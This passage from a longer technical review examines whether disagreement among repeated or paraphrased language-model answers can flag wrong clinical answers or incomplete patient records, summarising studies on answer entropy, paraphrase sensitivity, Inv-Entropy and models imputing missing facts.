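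Later work compared agreement with other confidence scores. One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, with 15 samples per question. The best agreement measure for each model had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.56 to 0.75 for treatment. Treatment questions may be harder for such scores because several treatments are often defensible but the answer key contains only one. Testoni and Calixto, describing this work, note that agreement outperformed token probabilities and stated confidence overall but was still not well calibrated.

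*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* examined ChatGPT-4's answers to licensing exam cases under five prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Higher repeatability was associated with accuracy only with the prompt for intuitive reasoning. With the other four, repeatability did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses. The repeatability scores probably reflect the whole response, including the reasoning, so they might not show a difference in how often the final diagnosis recurs.

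#### The pre-registered study of seven models

The study by Eryılmaz and colleagues is the most direct recent evidence. They preregistered their plan and ran seven open-weight models locally. To study disagreement, they had each model answer each question ten times from a plain prompt without examples, then tested how well answer entropy predicted mistakes. The paper is a preprint still under review at *JMIR AI*, which received it in August 2026, so the figures may change.

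| Dataset | Task | AUROC for wrong answers (95% interval) | Accuracy gain from abstaining on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long, invented patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions that a research abstract answers | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients went next | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

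All four AUROC intervals exclude 0.5, and all four accuracy gains were larger than those from abstaining on a random half of the cases. But an AUROC of 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing. On the emergency records, a hospital would have to send half of the cases to a clinician to reduce errors among the remaining answers by about four per hundred.

Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over the same ten samples, changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. A system that already votes can compute the entropy from the counts that the vote discards, with almost no extra computation.

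#### The benchmark across specialties

Testoni and Calixto found considerably higher values. They tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties, again with ten samples per question. They call their score semantic entropy, but they grouped answers by the option chosen, so it is the answer entropy defined above. The table gives results for seven of the models at a temperature of 1.

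| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The values may be higher partly because the software shuffled the answer options before every sample, so the prompt varied slightly each time. A model that doesn't know an answer and favours, say, the first option will pick different answers as the order changes, so shuffling can expose guesses that would look consistent if the prompt stayed the same. The questions were also different, mostly from examinations and practice tests, with one correct option out of four.

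Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, was among the least accurate but had one of the best AUROCs, and the highest at the main temperature of 0.6. This makes sense if a weak model's errors are mostly guesses, which vary between samples, while a stronger model more often repeats the same wrong answer when it errs. A good AUROC therefore doesn't make a model a good choice for a clinic. Llama-3.2-3B was wrong more than half the time at a temperature of 1, and its scores were poorly calibrated.

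The signal's performance also varied between specialties. In a separate test of three OpenAI models, Testoni and Calixto found that the AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was only 0.61 in gastroenterology. These differences are uncertain because accurate models make few errors to detect. GPT-4.1 got about 89% of the 145 cardiology questions right, so its AUROC there depends on roughly 15 wrong answers.

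In speech and language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.50 and an accuracy of 31%, and none of the ten open models exceeded 35% accuracy. Most of the open models scored above 70% in the other four less common specialties. Faulty answer keys could explain the uniformly low accuracy. They could also explain the AUROC, since a score cannot predict which answers a random key will mark as wrong.

#### Alternatives that need only one run

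Sampling ten times takes about ten times as much computation as answering once, so it should be compared with scores that need less computation. Testoni and Calixto found that the average token probability of the final answer, excluding the reasoning, gave an AUROC of only 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.74 for s1.1-32B, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for entropy. They also trained a simple regression on three features of the models' written reasoning: its length, the number of questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appeared. The regression reached 0.79 and 0.77 from a single run, but training it requires questions with known answers.

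Token probabilities did better in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical licensing questions. The difference may depend on which tokens are used, since an average over a full-sentence answer includes many words that have little to do with the choice of option. A hospital with access to token probabilities might therefore get a comparable signal from one run, at least for multiple-choice questions.

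### Why the signal is weakest on emergency records

The MIMIC-IV-ED result deserves the most attention because it is the only one of the four based on real patients' records. Eryılmaz and colleagues explain it by comparing self-agreement, or how closely a model's samples match each other, for right and wrong answers. On LongHealth it was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On the emergency records it was 0.83 and 0.79, so the models disagreed with themselves almost as much when they were right as when they were wrong. They conclude that disagreement detects arbitrary errors but misses those that a model makes every time.

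The task itself probably contributes. Whether an emergency patient is admitted or goes home depends partly on later test results, the response to treatment and the availability of beds. Suppose 100 patients arrive with identical notes, and the hospital later admits 70 and sends 30 home. Apart from sampling noise, the model produces the same spread of answers for each patient. If it always predicts admission, it will be wrong about 30 of them, and disagreement scores cannot distinguish those 30 from the other 70. Real notes are not identical, but the same limit applies to any error caused by something that happened after the note was written.

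The labels are also less certain than exam answers, because an answer is marked wrong if it differs from what the hospital did, and another doctor might have decided differently.

The number of possible answers may matter as well. When there are few options, a model that is guessing can look consistent by chance. Two independent random guesses agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, also had a low AUROC. Four datasets that differ in so many ways are too few to separate this effect from the others.

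The problem also occurs outside medicine. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and obtained an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 versus 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily because the models repeated many misconceptions with confidence.

Disagreement may be a good sign of an incomplete record even if its AUROC for errors is low. If many emergency notes lack decisive facts, a disagreement score that responded to those gaps would be raised for right and wrong answers alike, which is consistent with the self-agreement figures. The same figures would also result if the task was hard for the models for other reasons. The study did not label which notes were incomplete, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

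### How much depends on the model

How much a model disagrees with itself depends on the model as well as the record. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) ran three small models five times each on the 168 questions of an Iranian medical entrance examination, and found very large differences in self-disagreement between them. The models included Gaokerena-V, a version of Aya-Expanse-8B that the team had trained further on Persian medical text, and Med-Gemma, a separate medical model.

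| | Aya-Expanse-8B | Gaokerena-V | Med-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Questions with the same answer in all five runs | 44 | 10 | 168 |
| Questions where the five runs covered every option | 7 | 10 | 0 |

After the medical training, accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the number of questions with unanimous answers fell from 44 to 10. The accuracy gain amounts to only seven questions and could be chance, but the loss of consistency is too large to be explained that way. Ghassabi and colleagues suspect that consistency fell because Aya-Expanse was built from synthetic data written by several models, which may have left it with conflicting patterns that further training brought out. They did not test this explanation.

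They also report that entropy rose from 1.21 to 1.62, but give no unit. If every question had four options, both values are too high to be averages over the five-run splits, even in bits, so the counts are more reliable evidence.

Med-Gemma gave the same answer in all five runs to every question, and 62.5% of its answers were wrong. Its disagreement score was therefore the same for every question and could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Greedy decoding would produce identical answers across runs, so the repetition may reflect the software settings more than the model.

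A system that answered only when all five runs agreed would answer 26% of the questions on the same examination with Aya-Expanse, 6% with Gaokerena-V and 100% with Med-Gemma, although the three models are about equally accurate. A hospital therefore has to choose the cut-off separately for each model and check it again whenever the developer updates the model.

### Evidence on newer models

No published study appears to have tested how well sample disagreement detects wrong clinical answers from 2026 frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The available studies measure how often the answers repeat but do not relate this to errors.

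On examination-style questions, repeated samples may disagree too rarely for disagreement to be a useful signal for abstention. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* ran five older models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, five times each. The models gave the same answer all five times on 94.6% to 98.0% of the questions. Even in diagnosis, their best subject, average accuracy was only 85.8%, so most of the wrong answers must have been the same in all five runs. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, newer models such as ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash gave consistent answers across sessions on 92.7% to 94.5% of single-choice questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder.

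Answers to open questions can be equally consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the two models on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, with 30 runs per prompt, and found that their answers were highly consistent in meaning. However, the questions came from public discussion and did not require interpreting a patient's record.

Results differ on hospital data. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two clinical prediction benchmarks, with tasks such as judging whether a patient in intensive care would die within 24 hours or which unit a patient would move to next. The standard deviation of the model's overall score across runs was at most 0.4 points, but the share of questions with exactly the same answer in all five runs ranged from 29.7% to 74.9%, depending on the benchmark and how the model received its evidence. The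 overall score can stay stable when answers change because new errors offset corrected ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 three times on clinical questions and compared overall scores, so that comparison cannot show how often individual answers changed.

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a recent model can still produce plenty of disagreement when it works from patient data. Random decoding alone may not explain all of it. An answer could contain several items, and a change in any one counted as a different answer. In one of the two set-ups, the model searched for its own evidence, so two runs may have differed because the model read different parts of the record in each.

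## Disagreement across paraphrased prompts

Running one prompt many times cannot show whether the answer depends on its wording. Two doctors might describe the same patient as "78-year-old man, known hypertensive" and "man of 78 with high blood pressure", and a reliable model should treat both notes alike. Researchers test this by rewording the prompt and comparing the answers. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried both paraphrasing and random sampling at an early stage, though they studied models' explanations on maths and commonsense questions. The usual procedure has four steps:

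1. Write K wordings of the prompt, usually with the help of a language model, and keep every clinical fact the same.
2. Check the wordings and discard any that change a fact.
3. Run the model several times on each remaining wording.
4. Calculate the share of each answer, for each wording separately and for all of them pooled.

As with repeated samples, the software has to group answers by content. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example in which a change of vocabulary left the diagnosis correct but broke the output format the prompt required.

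### Disagreement within and between wordings

Let q_k be the shares of the answers under wording k, and let q̄ be the average of these shares over all K wordings. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

H(q̄) = (1/K) Σ H(q_k) + I(Y; W)

The first term is the average entropy within a wording, taken over all K wordings. I(Y; W) is the mutual information of the answer Y and the wording W, which measures how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero only if every wording produces the same shares of each answer. The table shows the calculation for three invented yes/no questions, each with five paraphrases.

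| Answers under the five paraphrases | Total (nats) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paraphrase splits 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Three always give yes, two always give no | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Three give yes 90% of the time, two give it 20% of the time | 0.664 | 0.395 | 0.269 |

Repeated sampling of a single prompt would detect only some of this disagreement. If each of five paraphrases splits 50/50 between yes and no, sampling any one of them reveals the uncertainty. If three always give yes and two always give no, the totals are still almost equal, but the answers to any one paraphrase look certain. A system that sampled only that paraphrase would answer yes or no depending on the note's wording.

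The terms aleatoric and epistemic are used inconsistently here too. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, call the between part epistemic when the wordings vary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula that varies clarifications of the question instead, and there the between part counts as aleatoric.

Sampling each wording only a few times inflates the estimate of the between part. Suppose a model answers yes half the time whatever the wording, so the true between part is zero. With five wordings and two samples of each, the two samples agree by chance half the time, so the within part averages about 0.35 nats. The pooled entropy is about 0.64 nats, which leaves 0.29 nats of apparent sensitivity to wording. With ten samples per wording, the error shrinks to about 0.04 nats.

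Cox and colleagues give a similar baseline for a score based on variance. With n samples per wording, the share of variance between wordings will be about 1/n even if wording has no effect. In their tests of Llama 2-Chat on general-knowledge questions, this share was 38% with two wordings and six samples of each, well above the baseline of 17%. With six wordings and two samples of each, it was 54%, but the baseline was 50%, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that wording matters.

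### More wordings or more samples

Each run takes the same compute whether it repeats a wording or uses a new one, so Cox and colleagues compared six samples of one wording with one sample of each of six wordings. They used GPT-3.5 and 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Embedding variance, their own score, represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how widely those lists spread.

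| Score | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.546 | 0.543 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Embedding variance | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.696 |

Rewording the questions helped with every score on TriviaQA, but helped less or not at all on Natural Questions. The gain also varied by model. With twelve runs per question on TriviaQA, the AUROC of Llama 2-Chat rose from 0.792 with one wording to 0.836 with six, while that of the base model, which had no chat training, rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. Clinical products mostly use chat-trained models, so they may benefit, but the models tested date from 2023 and none of the questions were clinical.

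Using a new wording for every run gives a better warning of errors, but it doesn't show whether the wording caused the disagreement. With only one answer per wording, there is no way to measure how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### What counts as a paraphrase of a patient's record

A small edit can turn a test of wording into a change of facts. These examples are invented.

| Original | Rewording | What has changed |
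|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | Has chest pain | The negation is gone |
| Possible TIA in 2019 | TIA in 2019 | A suspicion has become a diagnosis |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | The dose has doubled |
| Hypertension, no diabetes | Hypertension | A recorded fact is now missing |

In note C of the CHADS2 example, changing "?TIA 2019" to "TIA in 2019" would fix the score at 3, when the original note could support either 1 or 3. A model that changed its answer after this edit would be responding correctly to a different record. Ambiguous entries are especially hard to paraphrase because most clearer wordings rule out all but one meaning. It is safest to leave such entries unchanged and reword only the text around them.

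Paraphrases that change a question's meaning could easily affect the answers much more than wording does. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered questions about lung cancer and graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. On the 17 questions that asked for a decision about a particular patient, the average score was 0.62 with the original text, 0.60 with redundant context and 0.33 with a false premise. The false premise lowered the score far more than the redundant context did, but the test covered one model and few questions, and the scores measure answer quality rather than disagreement.

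Reordering the facts in a prompt may change a model's probabilities. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), which covered 24 scenarios, ordinary paraphrases kept the model's probabilities within a preset margin in 93.8% to 100% of cases. Putting the evidence first, without changing its content, kept them within that margin in only 70.8% to 81.3%.

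#### Checking that the meaning has survived

Software often checks paraphrases by embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, argue that this is inadequate for clinical text because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions and kept only those that passed a two-way entailment test, which semantic entropy also uses to group answers. A language model then judged the remaining rewordings, and a clinician audited them.

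Requiring entailment in both directions matters because a one-way test could miss edits in the table. "TIA in 2019" arguably entails "possible TIA in 2019", but the reverse is false. A note with "no diabetes" entails the same note without that phrase, but the reverse is also false. The method is probably less reliable on a 1,600-word hospital note, where one altered dose is a tiny part of the text, than on a short examination question.

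Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Compared to What?* that no rewording of a vignette is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, and one of their own paraphrases shows this. A patient writes that their arms sometimes ache after a sneeze and asks whether to worry. A light paraphrase changes the patient's "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense", which seems harmless. A heavier one adds that the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab, and asks whether it is urgent. The patient said neither of these things, and both could affect a decision about whether they need to be seen.

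Another check is whether the edit changes doctors' answers. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, changed the gender or tone of patient descriptions and asked physicians and five models for triage decisions. They then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points after the edits, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) to 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B).

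As they acknowledge, an unchanged yes/no recommendation does not show that two texts are clinically equivalent. A doctor may become less sure without changing the decision. Because the comparison is with physicians, it also does not show whether the models reacted to gender and tone in particular or would have reacted to any edit.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 examination vignettes, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. From the gender swap alone, one might have concluded that the model was biased.

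They then re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset that Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues built to compare models with human readers (*The MedPerturb Dataset*, 2025). They used a subset of 100 cases, half of them GPT-4 summaries of cancer patients and half health questions from Reddit. Each case has an original and four edited versions, which swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hedging ("maybe", "sort of") or make the tone more expressive. Each version comes with three yes/no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need to be seen, and whether they need a test, referral or other resource. The original study found that gender and style edits changed the models' decisions more than they changed the decisions of the human readers, who were medical students.

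#### The test against sampling noise

Yang and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B at a temperature of 0.7. For each of the 100 cases, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the answers to the original and edited text, then averaged the results. This divergence is the between-prompt part of the formula above with K = 2.

To estimate how large the average would be by chance, they pooled the 20 answers to each pair of prompts, shuffled them into two groups of ten and recomputed the divergence, 10,000 times. This accounts for the small samples, which inflate the divergence equally in the shuffled and real groups. In 14 of the 24 combinations of four edits, three questions and two models, the edit changed the answers significantly more than resampling did.

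#### The test against paraphrases

A second analysis compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed roughly the same share of the text. As the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%, the smaller model's rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on managing at home and from 5% to 13% on needing to be seen. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests across five measures of change, and only five tests were significant. The table counts a combination as exceeding the paraphrase if any of the five measures was significant.

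| Edit | Combinations | More change than resampling | Also more change than a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging added | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Expressive tone | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 24 | 14 | 2 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 were not significantly larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. This does not prove the effects are equal, because a hundred cases give limited statistical power. The two tests also use different data. The sampling test uses the ten answers, whereas the paraphrase test uses token probabilities or a majority vote over three answers. The paraphrase test is also stricter, because it requires the edit to change the answers by more than the paraphrase does on average. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 each difference explains.

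The paraphrase test can at least detect a strong effect. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Overly aggressive paraphrases also can't explain the null results for hedging. Hedging typically changed more than half of the text, and where the matching failed, the paraphrase always changed less text than the edit did.

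#### What this means for reading disagreement as a sign about the record

These results concern gender and tone, not missing facts, but the same reasoning applies. If harmless rewording alone changes a model's answers, paraphrases will produce disagreement even on some complete and unambiguous records. The amount depends on the model and on how much text the paraphrases alter. A hospital therefore can't conclude from high disagreement that something is wrong with a patient's record unless it knows how much disagreement the same paraphrasing procedure produces on complete records.

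The hedging edits come closest to an ambiguous record because they make the patient sound less sure of what happened. They changed the answers more than resampling did in all six combinations, but the tests could not distinguish their effect from that of a paraphrase in any of them. If that holds for real notes, it would be hard to use a score based on changed answers to tell a vague history from a clear one that had been rephrased.

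Many cases also produced no disagreement. For each combination of edit and question, at most 27 of the 100 cases had any dissenting answer among the 70B model's 20. Specialised medical training does not reliably reduce the remaining sensitivity to rewording. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models and found that the medical ones were not consistently more or less stable than general models of the same family and size.

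### A score built on paraphrases: Inv-Entropy

Some methods turn paraphrase disagreement into a more elaborate score. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, start from the observation that if several inputs have the same right answer, any variation in the model's answers to them must come from the model. They prove a version of this for smooth numerical functions, which motivates the method but does not directly cover text. The converse fails, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every input. Their method works as follows:

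1. A language model writes nine paraphrases of a question, which makes ten prompts with the original.
2. The model under test answers each prompt several times, and the software picks one answer per prompt at random.
3. The software measures how similar each prompt is to every other and scales each row of the resulting table to sum to one. Call this table P_x. The same procedure for the answers gives P_y.
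4. It multiplies the tables. Entry (j, i) of P_y P_x is the probability of starting at answer j, moving to a similar answer and then, from that answer's prompt, moving to prompt i, with similar items more likely at each move.
5. It adds up −p ln p over the ten diagonal entries p, where each answer meets its own prompt. It repeats this with other random picks from step 2 and averages the results.

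Suppose every prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to each of the others. If all ten answers are identical, every diagonal entry is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers fall into two unrelated groups of six and four, the score is 2.33, and if all ten are unrelated, it is 2.57. The score rises as the answers diverge, but it is above zero even when they all agree, and its range depends on how similar the paraphrases are.

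The table compares how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's right and wrong answers were separated by the score, semantic entropy, and the best of the other existing methods tested.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other existing method | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.788 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.703 |
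| MMLU (examinations in many subjects) | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.780 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.695 |

Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets, but the figures have margins of about ±0.04 to 0.06, and its lead over the next method is clearly larger than that only on MMLU. The comparison may also overstate its advantage over semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.579 on TriviaQA with GPT-3.5. Cox and colleagues measured 0.756 for semantic entropy on the same dataset, also with GPT-3.5. The questions and settings differed, but the gap is wide enough that the advantage needs independent confirmation.

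Song and colleagues got even better results with a second way of altering the prompt, which deletes keywords or replaces them with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms. Such edits may do little harm to a trivia question, but deleting "hypertension" from note A would lower the minimum CHADS2 score from 2 to 1, and the question would no longer be determinable. A clinical version of the method would have to avoid such edits.

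### Paraphrases of an incomplete record

There may be no published clinical test of abstention based on paraphrase disagreement. None of the signals used in the work below comes from rewording the patient's record. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) lists medical abstention systems that score the available evidence against a knowledge graph, ask follow-up questions, offer an explicit option to abstain, or detect questions outside a system's scope. Its own signal is how a consensus forms over several rounds of deliberation. Machcha and colleagues used the size of a conformal prediction set, which is a list of options built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Larger sets were associated with lower accuracy and more abstention.

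The case for using paraphrases in a clinic is therefore indirect. Paraphrases help detect wrong answers on general questions, and clinical models change their answers when the wording changes. A proper test would compare paraphrase disagreement with sample disagreement, using the same number of runs for each, on real notes that clinicians had labelled as complete or incomplete.

Even if the test succeeded, the method would still have a limit, because a fact missing from a record is also missing from every valid paraphrase of it. Note B does not mention a stroke or TIA, so five faithful paraphrases of it will not either. If the model assumes each time that there was none, all 50 answers in a test with ten samples per wording will be "not high risk", and the total disagreement and its within and between parts will all be zero. More paraphrases would not change this. A rewording such as "no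 other past illnesses" might change the answer, but it would add a fact that the original note does not contain.

Paraphrasing can expose a missing fact only if the model's assumption about it changes with the wording. For example, the model might assume no stroke when the note is terse but allow for one when the note is written in full sentences. The between-paraphrase part of the disagreement would then rise, but miscounting on a complete record could also raise it, as with repeated samples.

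## Does disagreement rise when facts are missing from the record?

The argument for using disagreement to detect incomplete records has four premises:

1. Removing a decisive fact from a record leaves more than one answer possible.
2. The model's answers then spread over those possible answers.
3. Repeated sampling or paraphrasing reveals the spread.
4. The spread stands out from the disagreement that other causes produce.

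The second premise fails for a model that assumes "no stroke" every time. The few relevant experiments give mixed results on how often models do this.

### Whether a removed fact was decisive

Some missing facts don't change the answer. For example, the patient in note A is at high risk whatever else the record omits. An experiment therefore has to remove a fact that the answer depends on, which is harder than it seems.

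For MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini edit examination questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private question bank. For each question, the model listed the key facts, picked the one whose absence would make the known correct answer hardest to reach, and rewrote the question without it. Annotators who reviewed 50 questions gave the removed information an average rating of 2.39 on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential). They judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of the 49 edited questions they labelled and could still answer the other 11 (22%) with confidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that questions often remain answerable even after a deliberate attempt to remove the best clue.

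The models' accuracy supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the original AMBOSS questions correctly and 60% of the edited ones. Guessing would give less than 20%, since the questions apparently averaged between five and six options. The remaining facts and the list of options were often enough to identify the right answer.

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) builds its cases from clinical scores, so software can check whether the missing items matter. Each pair contains a determinable case, which has enough information to settle the answer, and an undeterminable case of similar length with the same number of missing items. The model has to pick the determinable one. The researchers also fill in one missing item in either case, without changing whether it is determinable, to see if the extra information alone sways the model's choice. Such pairs could also be used to test disagreement,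 because a useful disagreement score would be higher for the undeterminable case, while one that reflected only the number of missing items would be equal for both.

### The case that answers spread

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, give the most explicit theory of why less information should bring more varied answers. They treat a language model as three steps. It interprets the prompt, decides on the content of a response and puts that content into words. If X is the prompt, Z_x the interpretation, Z_y the content and Y the final text, then

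H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z_x | X) + H(Z_y | Z_x) + H(Y | Z_y)

The first term on the right is uncertainty about what the prompt describes, and it shrinks as the prompt includes more relevant information. The second comes from imperfect reasoning. The third covers different phrasings of the same content and any randomness in the task itself, such as the outcome of a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model that has learned these steps perfectly, the entropy of the response falls as prompts become more informative.

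For note B, the first term would be the uncertainty about whether the patient has had a stroke or TIA. If the chance is 15%, this uncertainty is 0.42 nats, and adding the stroke history to the note removes it.

A real model may not behave like this. If it treats every note that doesn't mention a stroke as describing a patient who hasn't had one, the first term is zero before anyone adds the history, so adding it can't produce a drop.

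Even for an ideal model, more information reduces uncertainty only on average. Suppose a letter added to note B mentions a brief episode of arm weakness in 2019, which raises the chance of a past TIA from 15% to 50%. The entropy then rises from 0.42 to 0.69 nats, even though the record is more complete. Such cases matter because a hospital applies its cut-off to one record at a time.

#### Deleting text from medical questions

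Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on 100 MedQA questions. They deleted a growing share of the text by removing whole sentences, individual details identified by a language model, or random tokens, and drew 100 samples for each version at temperature 1. As they removed more text, accuracy fell and average entropy rose for every model, although in the smaller models entropy did not rise at every step. More text could also make up for a weaker model. Gemma 2 27B was more accurate with the full question than GPT-4o-mini was with up to 80% of it.

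This is the best evidence that answers vary more when information is missing, because it uses medical questions and many real samples. But deleting most of a question is very different from omitting one fact from a full record. A model that has lost most of the case can do little but guess among the options, so its answers vary. The results are also averages over 100 questions, so disagreement could have risen sharply on some questions and not changed on others.

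A later study outside medicine, *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), truncated the reading passages that accompany factual questions and also measured answer entropy. Its clearest results come from questions selected partly because their entropy changed with the passage, so the selection partly accounts for the pattern. The pattern was similar but weaker across the full set of questions, a difference the study attributes to questions that the models had memorised or answered with a bias. Memorisation could also weaken the effect in medical tests, since MedQA is public and a model may reproduce a memorised answer even after the question's key fact is removed.

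### How imputation produces agreement

The main objection to the second premise is that the model may impute missing facts the same way in every sample. Note B doesn't mention stroke. If the model treats this as "no stroke" in all ten samples, each gives a CHADS2 score of 1, and the entropy is zero even for patients who have had a stroke.

The chance that ten samples reveal the gap in the record depends on how often a run assumes a past stroke. The table gives the chance that all ten agree.

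| Share of runs that assume a past stroke | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

A model that assumed a stroke in 15% of its runs, matching the real frequency, would show some disagreement four times out of five, but it would never show any if it always assumed the most common value.

Sampling would often fail to reveal a rare missing fact even if the model's assumptions matched the real frequencies. If 2% of patients have a dangerous allergy that their notes omit, and the model assumes the allergy in 2% of its runs, all ten samples will agree that there is no allergy 82% of the time. Disagreement is therefore likely to be the weakest signal when the missing fact is unusual but would change the treatment, which is when clinicians most need a warning.

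Removing a fact can even reduce disagreement. Suppose the entry "?TIA 2019" in note C splits a model's ten answers 6 to 4. If somebody deletes the entry, the note becomes note B, and a model that assumes "no stroke" will answer "not high risk" all ten times. The entropy then drops from 0.67 nats to zero.

In ClinDet-Bench, 76% of the classified errors came from imputation, meaning the model assumed missing information. The models answered each prompt only once, so they might have made different assumptions if asked again.

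#### Answers from provably insufficient logs

*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer when the evidence provably cannot determine the answer. The test uses invented, non-clinical logs of commands sent to devices, such as "route to channel A", each marked as accepted or rejected. Models are asked, for example, which channel a device was using at a given time.

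The researchers cut each log short and looked for another complete log that would shorten to exactly the same text but give a different answer. If they found one, the visible text could not determine the answer. This is a strict version of the first premise because it produces both complete logs instead of relying on someone's judgement. They also identified cases where the shortened log was still enough to determine the answer. The prompt explained the rules and told the models to reply "UNDETERMINED" when the evidence did not settle the question.

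| Result | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient log: definite answer | 196 of 203 | 182 of 203 |
| Insufficient log: answer matched the full log | 87 of 203 | 85 of 203 |
| Insufficient log: abstained | 7 of 203 (3%) | 21 of 203 (10%) |
| Sufficient log: correct answer | 83 of 104 | 77 of 104 |
| Sufficient log: abstained | 4 of 104 (4%) | 23 of 104 (22%) |

Both models nearly always gave a definite answer even when the log lacked sufficient evidence. DeepSeek abstained about twice as often when the log was sufficient as when it was not. This comparison is rough because the sufficient and insufficient cases contain different mixes of questions, but it gives no sign that missing evidence made abstention more likely. More than 40% of the answers from insufficient logs still matched the full log, so an ordinary accuracy test would have marked them correct.

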